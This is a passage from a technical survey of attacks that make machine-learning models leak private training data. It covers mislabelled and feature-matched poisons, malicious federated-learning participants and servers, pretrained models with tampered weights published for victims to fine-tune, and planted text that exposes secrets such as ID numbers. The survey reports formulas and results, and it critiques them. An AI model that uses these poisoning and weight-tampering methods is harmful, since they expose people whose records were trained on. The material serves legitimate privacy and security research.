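With one of the extractors, 1,000 poisons, equal to 10% of the clean data, raised the AUC for CIFAR-10 airplanes from 0.69 to 0.93. The table below gives results for all five datasets, averaged over the classes attacked and the five extractors. It includes the clean-label version of the attack, which the next subsection describes.

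| Dataset | Poisons, as a share of the clean data | AUC, no poisons | AUC, dirty-label | AUC, clean-label | TPR at 1% FPR, dirty-label | TPR at 1% FPR, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 10% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 50% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
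| PatchCamelyon (tissue samples) | 50% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The budgets differ because Chen and colleagues added as many poisons as the victim had records per class. CelebA and PatchCamelyon have two classes each, so the attacker had to supply a third of the final training set and still gained less than on CIFAR-10. The attacker spread the poisons evenly over the labels, so some were correctly labelled pictures of the target class (100 of the 1,000 on CIFAR-10).

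Smaller budgets still help. With one extractor, ResNet50, 100 poisons (1% of the clean CIFAR-10 data) raised the average AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

On CIFAR-10, dirty-label poisoning lowered average test accuracy from 79% to 76%, but the poisons target only one of the ten classes. If the whole loss fell on that class, its accuracy would drop by nearly 30 points. Chen and colleagues concede that a victim who checks accuracy class by class may spot the poisoning more easily.

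On CIFAR-10, the attack had an AUC of 0.91 but a TPR of only 5% at a 1% FPR. If the scores were Gaussian with equal variance, that AUC would imply a TPR of about a third. The gap is probably due to the single cut-off, because the easiest non-members rank near the top of the attacker's list. At this FPR, if one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 5% of the attacker's positive answers would be correct. If half the candidates were members, 84% would be correct.

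LiRA, which judges each record against its own normal range, might have fixed this. Chen and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with 128 shadow models for each extractor. Dirty-label poisons raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.71, a smaller gain than before, and the TPR at a 1% FPR stayed below 1% for every extractor, with and without poisons. A TPR below the FPR is worse than random guessing, so the test probably had a flaw. The shadow models also seem to have trained only on clean records, a mistake that greatly weakens the attack when the victim's data contains poisons. The class attack clearly raises leakage on average, but these experiments do not show whether an attacker can use it to identify individual members with confidence.

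For the attack to work, the attacker's own pictures must closely resemble the victim's. When Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models with mislabelled airplanes and cats from STL-10, the AUC changed by between −0.02 and +0.07, compared with an average gain of 0.28 with matching pictures. The values of h barely changed, so the STL-10 airplanes were not among the victim's airplanes.

### Poisons with the right label

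A mislabelled airplane is unlikely to get past a careful reviewer. Many developers also collect unlabelled pictures from the web and pay people to label them, so an attacker who contributes pictures may have no say over their labels. Chen and colleagues designed a clean-label attack for this situation. To expose airplanes, the attacker:

1. chooses an airplane picture, x_base, and a picture x from another class, say a ship;
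2. alters the ship slightly to make a new picture, x*, whose features match those of the airplane;
3. adds x* to the victim's data, where its correct label is "ship".

The second step is an optimisation problem:

x* = argmin ‖g(x′) − g(x_base)‖₂, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here g is the feature extractor, and the search runs over candidate pictures x′. The first expression is the ordinary distance between two lists of features, and the second is the largest change to any single colour value. Chen and colleagues set ε to 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than about 6% of its range.

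To keep the search within this limit, they write each colour value of x′ in terms of an unrestricted variable w:

x′ = x_min + ½(tanh(w) + 1)(x_max − x_min)

where x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values the limit allows. Since tanh(w) always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a permitted picture. A standard optimiser can then adjust w freely, and Chen and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps per poison.

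A reviewer who looks at x* sees a ship with the label "ship". The victim's small classifier receives only g(x*), which resembles the features of an airplane, so x* acts as a mislabelled airplane and the attack works like the dirty-label version. It is weaker because the features match only approximately. On CIFAR-10, the average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the dirty-label attack, and the TPR at a 1% FPR was 2.1%, compared with 1.2% without poisons.

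The attacker must know which feature extractor the victim uses. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often build on public networks, but they name it as the attack's main limitation. Many developers also fine-tune the extractor on their own data. When Chen and colleagues did this at a low learning rate, the clean-label attack stopped working. With InceptionV3 as the extractor, the AUC was 0.619 without poisons and 0.618 with them. The same fine-tuning made the dirty-label attack stronger, raising its AUC to 0.956 and its TPR at a 1% FPR to 15%.

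The two poisons behave differently because the altered ship exploits a quirk of one particular network, whereas a mislabelled airplane really looks like an airplane. Further training on pictures labelled "ship" makes that network recognise the altered ship as a ship again. Plots of the features confirmed that the clean-label poisons had scattered among all the classes after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can separate a mislabelled airplane from other airplanes only by memorising details, and it gives the model many more parameters to memorise with.

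### Backdoors and altered copies

Backdoor poisons can also hide an attack, but the classic version failed to expose targets on CIFAR-10, as the previous section described. Goto and colleagues also tried three newer backdoors designed to be harder to detect. Without any poisons, the AUC was 0.60.

| Backdoor | AUC for membership, 1 to 16 triggered copies per target | How often the trigger worked | Test accuracy (90.9% without poisons) |
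|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (the classic version) | 0.55 to 0.57 | 94% to 95% | 91% |
| TaCT | 0.50 to 0.52 | 80% to 82% | 91% |
| LIRA (unrelated to the likelihood-ratio attack) | 0.49 to 0.51 | 16% to 70% | 43% to 68% |
| IBD | 0.60 to 0.64 | 12% to 16% | 71% to 77% |

The last two rows are weak evidence because those backdoors hardly worked. Both methods need about as many triggered pictures as clean ones, but Goto and colleagues planted at most 4,000 alongside 25,000 clean pictures. The negative result therefore rests on BadNets and TaCT, whose triggers mostly worked, and on one dataset with 20 models.

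Goto and colleagues define a successful backdoor as one that leaves the model's answers on clean records unchanged, but this attacker needs those answers to change. The clean-label poisons of Chen and colleagues are also hard to see, but they work because their features are close to those of the records under attack.

So far, altering poisoned images has helped attackers hide them but has reduced the leak. The altered copies that Tramèr and colleagues tried all did worse than exact copies. Any difference between a poison and its target probably lets the model fit both labels at once, which weakens the conflict the attacker wants. The same reasoning would explain why airplanes from STL-10 failed against CIFAR-10 models.

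### When the attacker supplies half the data

Poisoning half of a training set is plausible when two organisations train a model together. For example, two hospitals might each contribute their patients' records, and one might want to learn whom the other has treated. Tramèr and colleagues call this an untargeted attack because the dishonest party tries to expose all of the other party's records.

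The attacker gives all its own records, which come from the same population as the victim's, a single label chosen at random. If that label is "frog", half the training data consists of ships, cats, horses and other pictures, all labelled "frog". Pictures similar to one of the victim's ships are then labelled "frog" about as often as "ship". In the same way, every victim record outside the frog class becomes something of an outlier.

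In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each party contributed 12,500 images. The attacker trained shadow models on its fixed set of poisons combined with fresh samples of honest data, then ran LiRA on 25,000 images, half of them members. Poisoning raised the TPR at a 0.1% FPR from 9% to 16%, and lowered the FPR at a 50% TPR from 24% to 3%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a positive answer at the 50% TPR is right 14% of the time instead of 2%. At the 0.1% FPR, it is right 62% of the time instead of 48%.

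If IN and OUT scores follow Gaussian curves of equal width, both poisoned results correspond to a gap of about 2 standard deviations between them. Eight mislabelled copies aimed at one picture gave a gap of 3.3. Poisoning half the training set therefore produces a smaller gap per record than a handful of well-aimed poisons, but it does so for thousands of records at once.

The gain is again largest for records that were safe before. Among the 5% of images hardest to attack, the TPR at a 0.1% FPR rose from 0.1% to 3.7%, while the most exposed 5% were hardly affected. Capping the loss that each record can contribute weakens the targeted attack, but at a moderate setting it made no difference to this one.

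Tramèr and colleagues compared several other ways to fill the attacker's half. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, choosing wrong labels at random or relabelling every picture as the next class in the list worked less well than giving every picture the same label. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, random labels worked slightly better against a support vector machine. Mislabelled pictures from other datasets and pictures of pure noise worked less well than mislabelled pictures of the usual kind. Airplane pictures from another dataset had also failed in the class attack.

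Tramèr and colleagues showed the same idea in a small experiment on support vector machines. These classifiers may store the training records that determine their boundary, called support vectors, and anyone who can open the model file can then read them. The researchers trained classifiers on 2,000 pictures of two types of clothing and added 200 mislabelled ones. The number of clean training pictures that served as support vectors rose from 121 to 512 for a linear classifier and from 176 to 642 for a more flexible one. The mislabelled pictures blurred the boundary between the classes, so the classifier had to keep more of the victim's records to define it.

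### Why secure computation does not help

Two organisations that distrust each other can train a model together using secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. In the classic example, Yao's millionaires problem, two people find out who is richer without revealing how much either one owns. The protocols guarantee that nobody learns more than they would if everyone gave their data to a perfectly trustworthy outsider who returned only the result.

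Secure computation guarantees that the protocol reveals nothing beyond its result. This is very useful in the millionaires' problem, where the result is a single bit. When the result is a neural network, however, the guarantee doesn't cover the network itself, which leaks membership information. Even a trusted outsider would train the same model and return it to the same attacker.

The guarantee also lets each party choose what data it puts in. A hospital that gives all its records the same label can follow the protocol correctly and still increase what the model reveals about the other hospital's patients. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this model of security does not capture every way a participant can breach privacy.

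Encryption may even protect the poisoner, because it prevents the honest hospital from looking through its partner's records and seeing that every label is the same. The hospital could notice that the finished model does badly on its own patients, but if both parties receive the model when training ends, the attacker already has what it needs to infer membership.

### Interfering while the model trains

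The poisoners described so far act only once, but in federated learning an attacker can intervene in every training round and observe the effects. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) showed in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* how a participant or the server could use this to infer membership, four years before the data-poisoning attacks.

Their active attack runs the training algorithm backwards on the target. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters W in the direction that reduces the loss. The attacker changes them in the direction that increases the loss L on a target x:

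W ← W + γ · ∂L(x)/∂W

where γ sets the size of the step. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker makes this change to its copy of the model and uploads it.
2. The server averages it with the other copies and sends out the result, which is now worse on x.
3. Each honest participant trains on its own records. If x is among them, its loss is now large, so training corrects it abruptly. If nobody has x, nothing in the training data pulls the loss back down.
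4. The attacker examines the next version of the model and repeats the process.

This resembles planting mislabelled copies, which also lower the model's confidence on the target. A participant in federated learning can repeat it in each round, on many records at once, without planting any false records. Over the rounds, the model's gradient on non-members grows, while its gradient on members stays close to its gradient on ordinary training records.

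Nasr and colleagues trained a separate neural network to guess membership from the gradients, layer outputs and losses that the attacker collects over several rounds. They tested the attack with four participants, using CIFAR-100, shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital records (Texas100). The table gives the share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members, so blind guessing scores 50%.

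| Attacker | CIFAR-100 (DenseNet) | Purchase100 | Texas100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, passive | 72.2% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Participant, raising the loss | 76.7% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
| Server, passive | 79.2% | 72.4% | 66.4% |
| Server, raising the loss | 82.1% | 75.4% | 69.5% |
| Server, isolating the victim | 84.3% | 75.3% | 69.3% |
| Server, doing both | 87.3% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

A server that isolates a victim stops sending it the averaged model, so the victim keeps training on its own records alone. Those records then affect the victim's model more, because averaging would otherwise dilute their effect.

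Each test of the active attack used 100 members and 100 non-members, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. A gain of three or four points in one column could therefore be chance, but raising the loss helped both kinds of attacker on every dataset and network that Nasr and colleagues tried. A more serious limitation is that the attacker must already know some members, because it trains the guessing network on them. In these experiments, the number of known members equaled half of one participant's dataset. Bai and colleagues point out that such knowledge may be hard to obtain where privacy rules are strict, as in medicine. Nasr and colleagues also report overall accuracy rather than the TPR at a low FPR, so their figures cannot be compared with those for poisoned data.

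Passive attacks were also less accurate with more participants. On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, an older network, a passive participant guessed membership correctly 89% of the time with one other participant and 67% of the time with four others. Attacks were much more accurate later in training. With the same network, a passive server was right 57% of the time when it watched five of the first 25 rounds and 85% of the time when it watched five rounds between the 100th and the 300th. The model learns features common to all the data early on and starts to fit unusual records only later.

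Because a server sees each participant's update separately, it can also learn who holds a record. Bai and colleagues call this a source-level attack and give the example of hospitals training a model to diagnose COVID-19, where the attacker learns both that a patient's record was used and which hospital treated the patient. An ordinary participant sees only the average of the updates, so it usually cannot tell who holds a record. It can when there are only two parties, since any training record that is not its own must belong to the other.

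### Newer attacks on federated learning

A participant who raises the loss on chosen records may send an unusual update, which some servers' averaging rules could discard as an outlier. Zhang and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Bai and colleagues, designed their attack to get past such rules. The attacker searches for the update that most harms the model's performance on the targets and adds the effect of a "cover" dataset to make it look ordinary. If the model gets a target wrong straight after the attack and right again in later rounds, someone has probably been training on that target.

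A dishonest server has more options. Gu and colleagues (2022) let it pick the victim in every round instead of choosing participants at random, which makes the victim reveal more. Pichler and colleagues (2022) let it rewrite part of the network, using units that compute

output = max(0, w·x + b)

A unit like this outputs zero whenever w·x + b is negative, and training on that input leaves w and b unchanged. The server sets w and b so that the unit responds to the target record and stays at zero for other records. If the participant's copy returns with w or b changed, the participant trained on the target. When the server can isolate the target in this way, it no longer has to infer membership from a small difference between two distributions. Bai and colleagues note that the approach needs a malicious server and suits only certain kinds of network.

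Cryptography offers only partial protection here. Secure aggregation lets a server average the updates without seeing any one of them, which removes a curious server's advantage. Bai and colleagues list malicious participants as its weak point. Hiding the individual updates also prevents anyone from picking out one that an attacker has tampered with.

Interfering with training can also expose an attacker. *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* describes passive attacks as among the hardest to detect, because neither the server nor any participant has to behave differently. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that an insider often has little need to take that risk. On every dataset, a server that only observed did at least as well as a participant that actively raised the loss, so an attacker's position in training mattered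 more than whether it interfered.

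## Tampered starting models and fine-tuning text

An attacker with no part in training can still supply the model it starts from. Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that hosts more than a million. The attacker takes a good public model, alters its weights and publishes the result. The victim fine-tunes it on private records and offers the finished model to the public, and the attacker then queries it. Searching the victim's data for poisons would not help, because the attacker has added nothing to it.

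### Changing the loss on chosen records

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, studied an attacker who knows the target records before publishing the model. The attacker also has some clean data from the same population, with none of the targets in it. Training a large model from nothing would cost too much, so the attacker starts from a clean pretrained model. The attacker leaves its architecture alone, because a victim is more likely to notice a change in the code than a change in the weights. The attacker then trains the model to minimise

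(α / |D_aux|) · Σ L(x, y) over D_aux − ((1 − α) / |D_target|) · Σ L(x, y) over D_target

where D_aux is the clean data, D_target is the set of targets, L is the loss and α sets the balance between the two terms. The clean-data term keeps the model good at its job, since nobody would download a broken one. The target term carries a minus sign, so minimising the total raises the loss on the targets.

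The victim's fine-tuning then separates members from non-members. A target in the victim's data starts with a very high loss, so it produces large gradients and training brings its loss down. The loss on a target outside the data falls only as far as training on similar records lowers it. The federated participant who raises the loss on chosen records exploits the same difference but can repeat the attack in every round, whereas an attacker who tampers with the starting model acts once, before the victim has chosen a dataset.

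Raising the loss on the targets worked for image models but gave no comparable gain for language models. For language models, Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, which lowers the loss on the targets so that the published model has already memorised them. Fine-tuning then reinforces the memorisation of targets that are in the victim's data, while the model gradually forgets the other targets and its loss on them rises.

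It is unclear why language models need the opposite treatment. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues suggested that a language model's loss is hard to raise as high as an image model's. In the published version, they suggest instead that the two kinds of model may memorise differently, and leave the question open.

Lowering a target's loss in the starting model exposes its membership, whereas adding correctly labelled copies to the training data hides it, probably because the copies' effect lasts longer. The copies keep the model confident on the target throughout training, whether or not the original is present. The effect of tampering with only the starting weights fades unless the victim's own data includes the target.

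### What the tampering achieves

For image models, Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They chose 1,000 targets, fine-tuned on a random half of each dataset for five epochs (passes through the data) and ran LiRA with 16 shadow models. For text, they mainly used GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles mixed with 1,000 short records of personal details, half of which served as targets. In a third experiment, they used ClinicalBERT, a medical language model, with synthetic patient records.

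| Model and data | TPR at 1% FPR, clean start | TPR at 1% FPR, tampered start | AUC, clean | AUC, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo, invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% | 0.87 | 0.998 |
| GPT-Neo, ai4Privacy personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% | 0.86 | 0.995 |
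| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | 56.0% | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a member. On the ai4Privacy records, a positive answer at a 1% false positive rate would be right 5% of the time with a clean starting model and 47% of the time with a tampered one.

Tampering reduces accuracy only slightly. The tampered CLIP model classified 61.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly before fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for the clean one. After fine-tuning the two were nearly equal, at 74.8% and 75.0%. GPT-Neo's loss on ordinary text did not change, and its average score on six standard benchmarks fell from 55.9 to 54.5. A victim would need a trusted copy of the same model to notice differences like these.

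The figures for personal details probably overstate the gain from tampering, for two reasons. Each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes it much easier to memorise than a record that appears once. The attacker also used a weak test, comparing the model's loss with one cut-off for all targets and training no shadow models. If IN and OUT scores were Gaussian with equal variance, the clean model's AUC of 0.86 would imply a TPR of about 21%, but the attack identified only 4.9% of members. After tampering, the AUC implies 91% and the attack identified 87%. Tampering therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of shadow models, as mislabelled copies did on CIFAR-10, by giving every target roughly the same normal range. A better passive attack would have had a higher TPR before tampering.

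In the medical experiment, the result for the tampered model hardly changed between the first and published versions of the paper, but the measured gain fell sharply because the baseline was higher. Tampering raised the TPR from 2.4% to 93.3% in the first version, a factor of 39, and from 56.0% to 91.0% in the published version, a factor of about 1.6.

Records that the attacker had not targeted also leaked. On ai4Privacy, the TPR for these records was 66.4% at a 1% FPR. The paper's text prints this as "0.664%", but it also prints the results for targeted records and the clean model as "0.874%" and "0.049%", which match fractions in its results table. A TPR of 0.664% at that FPR would also be worse than guessing. Mislabelled copies of CIFAR-10 pictures had no such effect on other pictures. The personal details all come from one collection, so a model that has learned to memorise some of them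 may well memorise the rest more quickly. An attacker who knows what kind of record the victim holds may therefore not need the records themselves.

The victim's choices affect the attack's outcome more than the attacker's do. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights at low precision, using 8 or 4 bits each.

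| Fine-tuning or serving method (GPT-Neo, ai4Privacy) | TPR at 1% FPR, clean start | TPR at 1% FPR, tampered start |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Full fine-tuning with random noise in the inputs | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, served at 8 bits | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, served at 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% |
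| Full fine-tuning, showing only the five most likely words | 2.8% | 44.8% |

When fine-tuned with 4-bit QLoRA, the tampered model leaked no more than a clean model did after full fine-tuning. Serving a fully fine-tuned model at 4 bits also reduced leakage, but raised its loss on ordinary text from 3.19 to 3.58. The attack's true-positive rate was still high after 20,000 fine-tuning steps, so longer fine-tuning is not a reliable defence.

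Wen and colleagues also tried to infer membership from individual weights by looking for weights that change a lot only when the target record is in the training data. In any single pair of medical models, one to two million weights did this. Fewer than 50 did so in all seven pairs, and none of those reappeared when the researchers changed the comparison record. Training hides random words from this kind of model, and that randomness was enough to obscure the signal.

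### Unlearning noisy copies

To reduce overfitting, developers often train a model on slightly altered copies of each record along with the original, which discourages it from memorising exact wording. The attacker in *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, training the model to do badly on noisy copies of the candidate records in which 10% of the characters or 30% of the words have been changed. When the model is then fine-tuned on an original record, it tends to fit the exact text.

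Researchers call training a model to do badly on certain records unlearning, and normally use it to remove information. Without a limit it would ruin the model, so Rashid and colleagues bound it:

θ′ = θ + η · ∇L(θ; noisy copies), subject to L(θ′; ordinary text) ≤ a fixed limit

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The ordinary text is 500 passages from Wikipedia.

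The experiments used 500 members and 500 non-members, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. For personal details, the best passive attack subtracted the original pretrained model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss and had a TPR of 19.2% at a 1% FPR. With the tampered starting model, the same test had a TPR of up to 61.6%. For news abstracts, the TPR rose from 8.2% to 24%, but with a different test that used only the fine-tuned model's loss. Subtracting the original model's loss found at most 2.4% of members there. An attacker has to pick the test before knowing which will work, so quoting the best result for each dataset overstates the attack's success.

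With LoRA fine-tuning, most of the gain at low FPRs disappeared. For personal details, the TPR at a 1% FPR was 7.4% with the clean starting model and at most 10.6% with the tampered one. Results with 4-bit QLoRA were similar. Tampering still improved average attack performance, raising the AUC from 0.69 to 0.77.

Rashid and colleagues also reran the attack of Wen and colleagues on the news abstracts and found almost no benefit. Its TPR at a 1% FPR was 9.6%, compared with 8.2% for the clean model, and its AUC was slightly lower. They explain that memorising all the candidates in advance lowers the loss of non-members as well as members, and that fine-tuning does not separate the two groups enough. Although competitors ran this test, on a kind of text that Wen and colleagues never tried, it suggests that the 87% is specific to short, repeated, formulaic records and that ordinary prose would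 leak far less.

### A head start in the victim's subject

Both attacks require the attacker to hold the candidate records before publishing the model. *PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. The attacker needs only other text from the same source, such as emails from the same company.

Fine-tuning usually begins by teaching the model what the new records have in common. After that, the model can only reduce its loss further by memorising details of individual records. Liu and colleagues' attacker teaches the model the common features in advance by training it on similar text. The victim's fine-tuning then reaches the memorising stage almost at once, so a victim who trains for a fixed number of epochs spends nearly all of them on memorising.

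A head start would shorten training for a victim who stops as soon as the model performs well enough. For such a victim, the attacker publishes a worse model, made by scaling down some of the weights that control how the model relates words to one another. The victim then needs more passes through the private data to reach the same performance, and each pass exposes every record again. The attacker can encourage either habit in the model's documentation. If the victim also follows a suggested fine-tuning method, the attacker can prepare the weights to suit it, but the basic attack does not require this.

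At the end, the attacker scores each record by

L(x; fine-tuned model) − L(x; reference model)

and calls it a member if the difference is low enough. The reference model corrects for text that any model finds easy, and the tampered starting model serves this purpose. Most of the attack's strength lies in this subtraction. When Liu and colleagues left it out, using one epoch of preparation, the AUC for a collection of Enron emails was 0.556 with the tampered start and 0.550 with the clean one. Anyone can make the correction, however, because the starting model is public.

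With the subtraction and four epochs of preparation, the attack worked well against GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. When the victim used adapters, small trainable modules added to a frozen model, the TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 8.5% to 16.2% on the Enron emails and from 11.5% to 92.3% on medical abstracts. The comparison is fair because the attacker facing the clean model also had a reference model trained on the same extra data.

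Liu and colleagues emphasize larger gains, of 8, 131 and 36 times, at an FPR of 0.01%, but their test sets were too small to measure that rate. The Enron percentages are all multiples of about 0.15%, which implies about 670 members and as many non-members, so an FPR of 0.01% allows no false positives. On that dataset, the eightfold gain means finding 16 members instead of two.

The tampered model also predicted text better than the clean one. After fine-tuning, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) on the Enron emails was 17.2, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, so a victim choosing by performance would pick the tampered model. The basic version of the attack is also hard to tell apart from an honest service, since a research group that trains a model on medical text and shares it with hospitals has done much the same thing. Some of this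 leakage may therefore occur even when the model's publisher is honest.

| | Wen and colleagues | Rashid and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs beforehand | Target records and clean data | Candidate records and ordinary text | Other text from the victim's source |
| Largest model tested | 2.7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 774 million |
| Source of the figures below | GPT-Neo 125M, personal details | Llama-2 7B, personal details | GPT-2 117M, Enron emails |
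| TPR at 1% FPR, full fine-tuning | 4.9% to 87.4% | 19.2% to 61.6% | 14.2% to 30.2% |
| TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA | 2.0% to 32.6% | 7.4% to 10.6% | 3.1% to 17.4% |

The results can't be used to rank the methods, because the datasets, models and passive tests all differ. But the attacks are consistently much less effective when the model is fine-tuned with LoRA.

Tampering with the weights can also help an attacker recover records they have never seen. Rashid and colleagues prompted their Llama-2 model with the first 20% of each of 500 news abstracts from the fine-tuning data. It completed 177 correctly after tampering and 93 without. Recovering the content of training data is called extraction, and it is harder than testing whether a known record was in the data. Rashid and colleagues also describe a 2024 attack by Feng and Tramèr that plants traps in the weights to capture fine-tuning records,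 but the attacker must be able to inspect the finished model.

### Planting text around a secret

Adding text to the training data gives an attacker another way to extract secrets from a model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on small versions of GPT-2 trained on about three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text. They inserted a 125-token prefix into this text, followed by a random six-digit number, the secret. The attacker knows the prefix and tries to learn the number.

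The attacker gives the model the prefix, followed by each of the million possible numbers in turn, and ranks the numbers by how likely the model finds them. Exposure measures how much this tells the attacker, in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With a million candidates, a secret ranked first has an exposure of 19.9 bits, and one ranked in the middle has 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

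Ranking by the model's confidence alone gave an average of only 3.1 bits, because numbers such as 123456 are common in ordinary text and come out ahead of the true secret. The attacker can correct for this with shadow models that never saw the secret. For a prefix p and a candidate c, the corrected score is

log f(p + c) − (1/N) · Σ log gᵢ(p + c)

where f is the model under attack and g₁ to g_N are the shadow models. Every model finds 123456 likely, so its corrected score is low. Only the model under attack is unusually confident about the true secret. Two shadow models raised the average exposure to 7.1 bits, and more of them raised it to 7.4.

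One way poisoning increases exposure is suffix poisoning, in which the attacker plants copies of the prefix followed by a string of zeros. Text has no labels to falsify, but the zeros act like a wrong label by making the model confident in a false continuation, which gives the single true one more influence. With 64 copies, or 0.3% of the dataset, average exposure rose to 9.2 bits.

In prefix poisoning, the attacker chooses the text that comes before the secret. The attacker could do this by writing the form that people fill in, or by sending the victim a message just before the victim types the secret. Secrets were much more exposed when they followed computer code, random tokens or sequences that were very unlikely under the model. Text in another language and sequences that the model could easily predict made no difference.

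| What the attacker can do | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Rank by the model's confidence | 3.1 bits |
| Choose the prefix and plant suffixes, without shadow models | 7.3 bits |
| Train shadow models, without poisoning | 7.4 bits |
| Train shadow models and plant suffixes | 9.2 bits |
| Train shadow models, choose the prefix and plant suffixes | 11.4 bits |

With shadow models alone, the attacker needed 9,018 guesses to find half of the secrets. Adding both kinds of poisoning cut this to 230. Poisoning alone worked about as well as shadow models alone. Poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens of the prefix, about six English words.

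### Why ranking secrets resembles membership inference

Testing a candidate number is a form of membership inference, because the attacker must decide whether the prefix followed by that number was in the training data. Like the offline version of LiRA, the corrected score compares the model's confidence with that of models that did not train on the record. The attack by Liu and colleagues makes the same comparison with a single reference model.

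The guess counts can therefore be read as error rates. Finding half of the secrets within 230 guesses out of a million corresponds to a TPR of 50% at an FPR of about 0.02%. Needing 9,018 guesses corresponds to an FPR of 0.9%. Poisoning raised the share of secrets found within 100 guesses, an FPR of 0.01%, from 10% to 42%. These rates are not interchangeable with those for pictures or patients, where the non-members are other records from a population, because the non-members here are wrong numbers after one known prefix.

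Extraction also gives the attacker an advantage over ordinary membership inference, because the attacker knows that exactly one candidate is right and only has to rank the candidates, without choosing a cut-off. A list of 230 guesses is short if the attacker can check each one, as with a code that a website will accept or reject, but it is of little use if the attacker has no way to confirm the right number.

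### Raising the loss around the secret

Two papers from 2026 study text poisoning, and both measure extraction, not membership. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who knows the form of a record, such as "SSN number for Alice is" followed by nine digits, but not the digits. The attacker plants records with the same opening and random digits, and trains the model to do badly on them. Training on the victim's own data pushes the model to do well on the true number. The model can meet both objectives only by memorising that number as an exception.

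Ordinary training on random numbers would have the opposite effect, because it would teach the model to consider them plausible. The strongest version of the attack therefore lets the attacker change the loss function for the planted records, which is close to running the victim's training. A malicious participant in federated learning has this power over its own copy of the model. For an attacker who can only contribute text, Al Mamun and colleagues put a few extra tokens, q, in front of each planted record and search for

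q* = argmin [1 − cos(g(q), −g⁺)]

where g(q) is the change that ordinary training would make on the planted record with q in front, and g⁺ is the change it would make without q. The cosine is close to 1 when two changes point in the same direction. Training normally on the finished record then pushes the model much as deliberately training it to do badly would. The search requires a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

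The researchers planted 100 secrets and counted a secret as exposed if the finished model gave it a probability above 50%. An attacker could usually recover such a secret within two tries. Without poisoning, at most 1% of secrets were exposed on any model. An attacker who controlled the loss function exposed 99% or 100%, and one malicious participant among ten in federated learning exposed 83% to 100%. Poisoned text alone exposed 54% to 76% on models with 82 to 355 million parameters and 98% to 100% on three Llama models with 1 to 13 billion.

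The attack worked best with 100 planted records per secret, so exposing 100 secrets takes 10,000 records. In the experiment with models that read both pictures and text, that was equal to about 5% of the victim's 200,000 records. Planting 50 records per secret gave the secret a probability of only 9%, and planting 500 or more also weakened the attack. Tramèr and colleagues planted 64 copies per secret. An attacker who wants only one person's number could feasibly plant 64 or 100.

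Al Mamun and colleagues also report a way around differential privacy, and this result is weaker than they present it. They trained with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits each record's effect on the model and adds random noise. The poisoned model then never produced the secret by itself. They went on to score each candidate by

(average loss on slightly altered versions − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate

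which is high when a candidate sits at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss. This is another calibrated membership test, with neighbouring numbers in place of shadow models. The true secret ranked first only at noise levels for which the paper lists epsilon as infinite, meaning that there was no privacy guarantee to evade. At an epsilon of 10, the secret's score was below the average for the decoys and it was merely somewhere in the top 100, which suggests that the list was not much longer than that. The whole test concerns one secret in one model of 124 million parameters.

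### Asking for other people's questions

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker knows how the private record begins. In their setting, a company collects questions and answers from the public to fine-tune a model, and one contributor wants to recover the questions others sent in. The attacker sees only the finished model's text output, not its probabilities.

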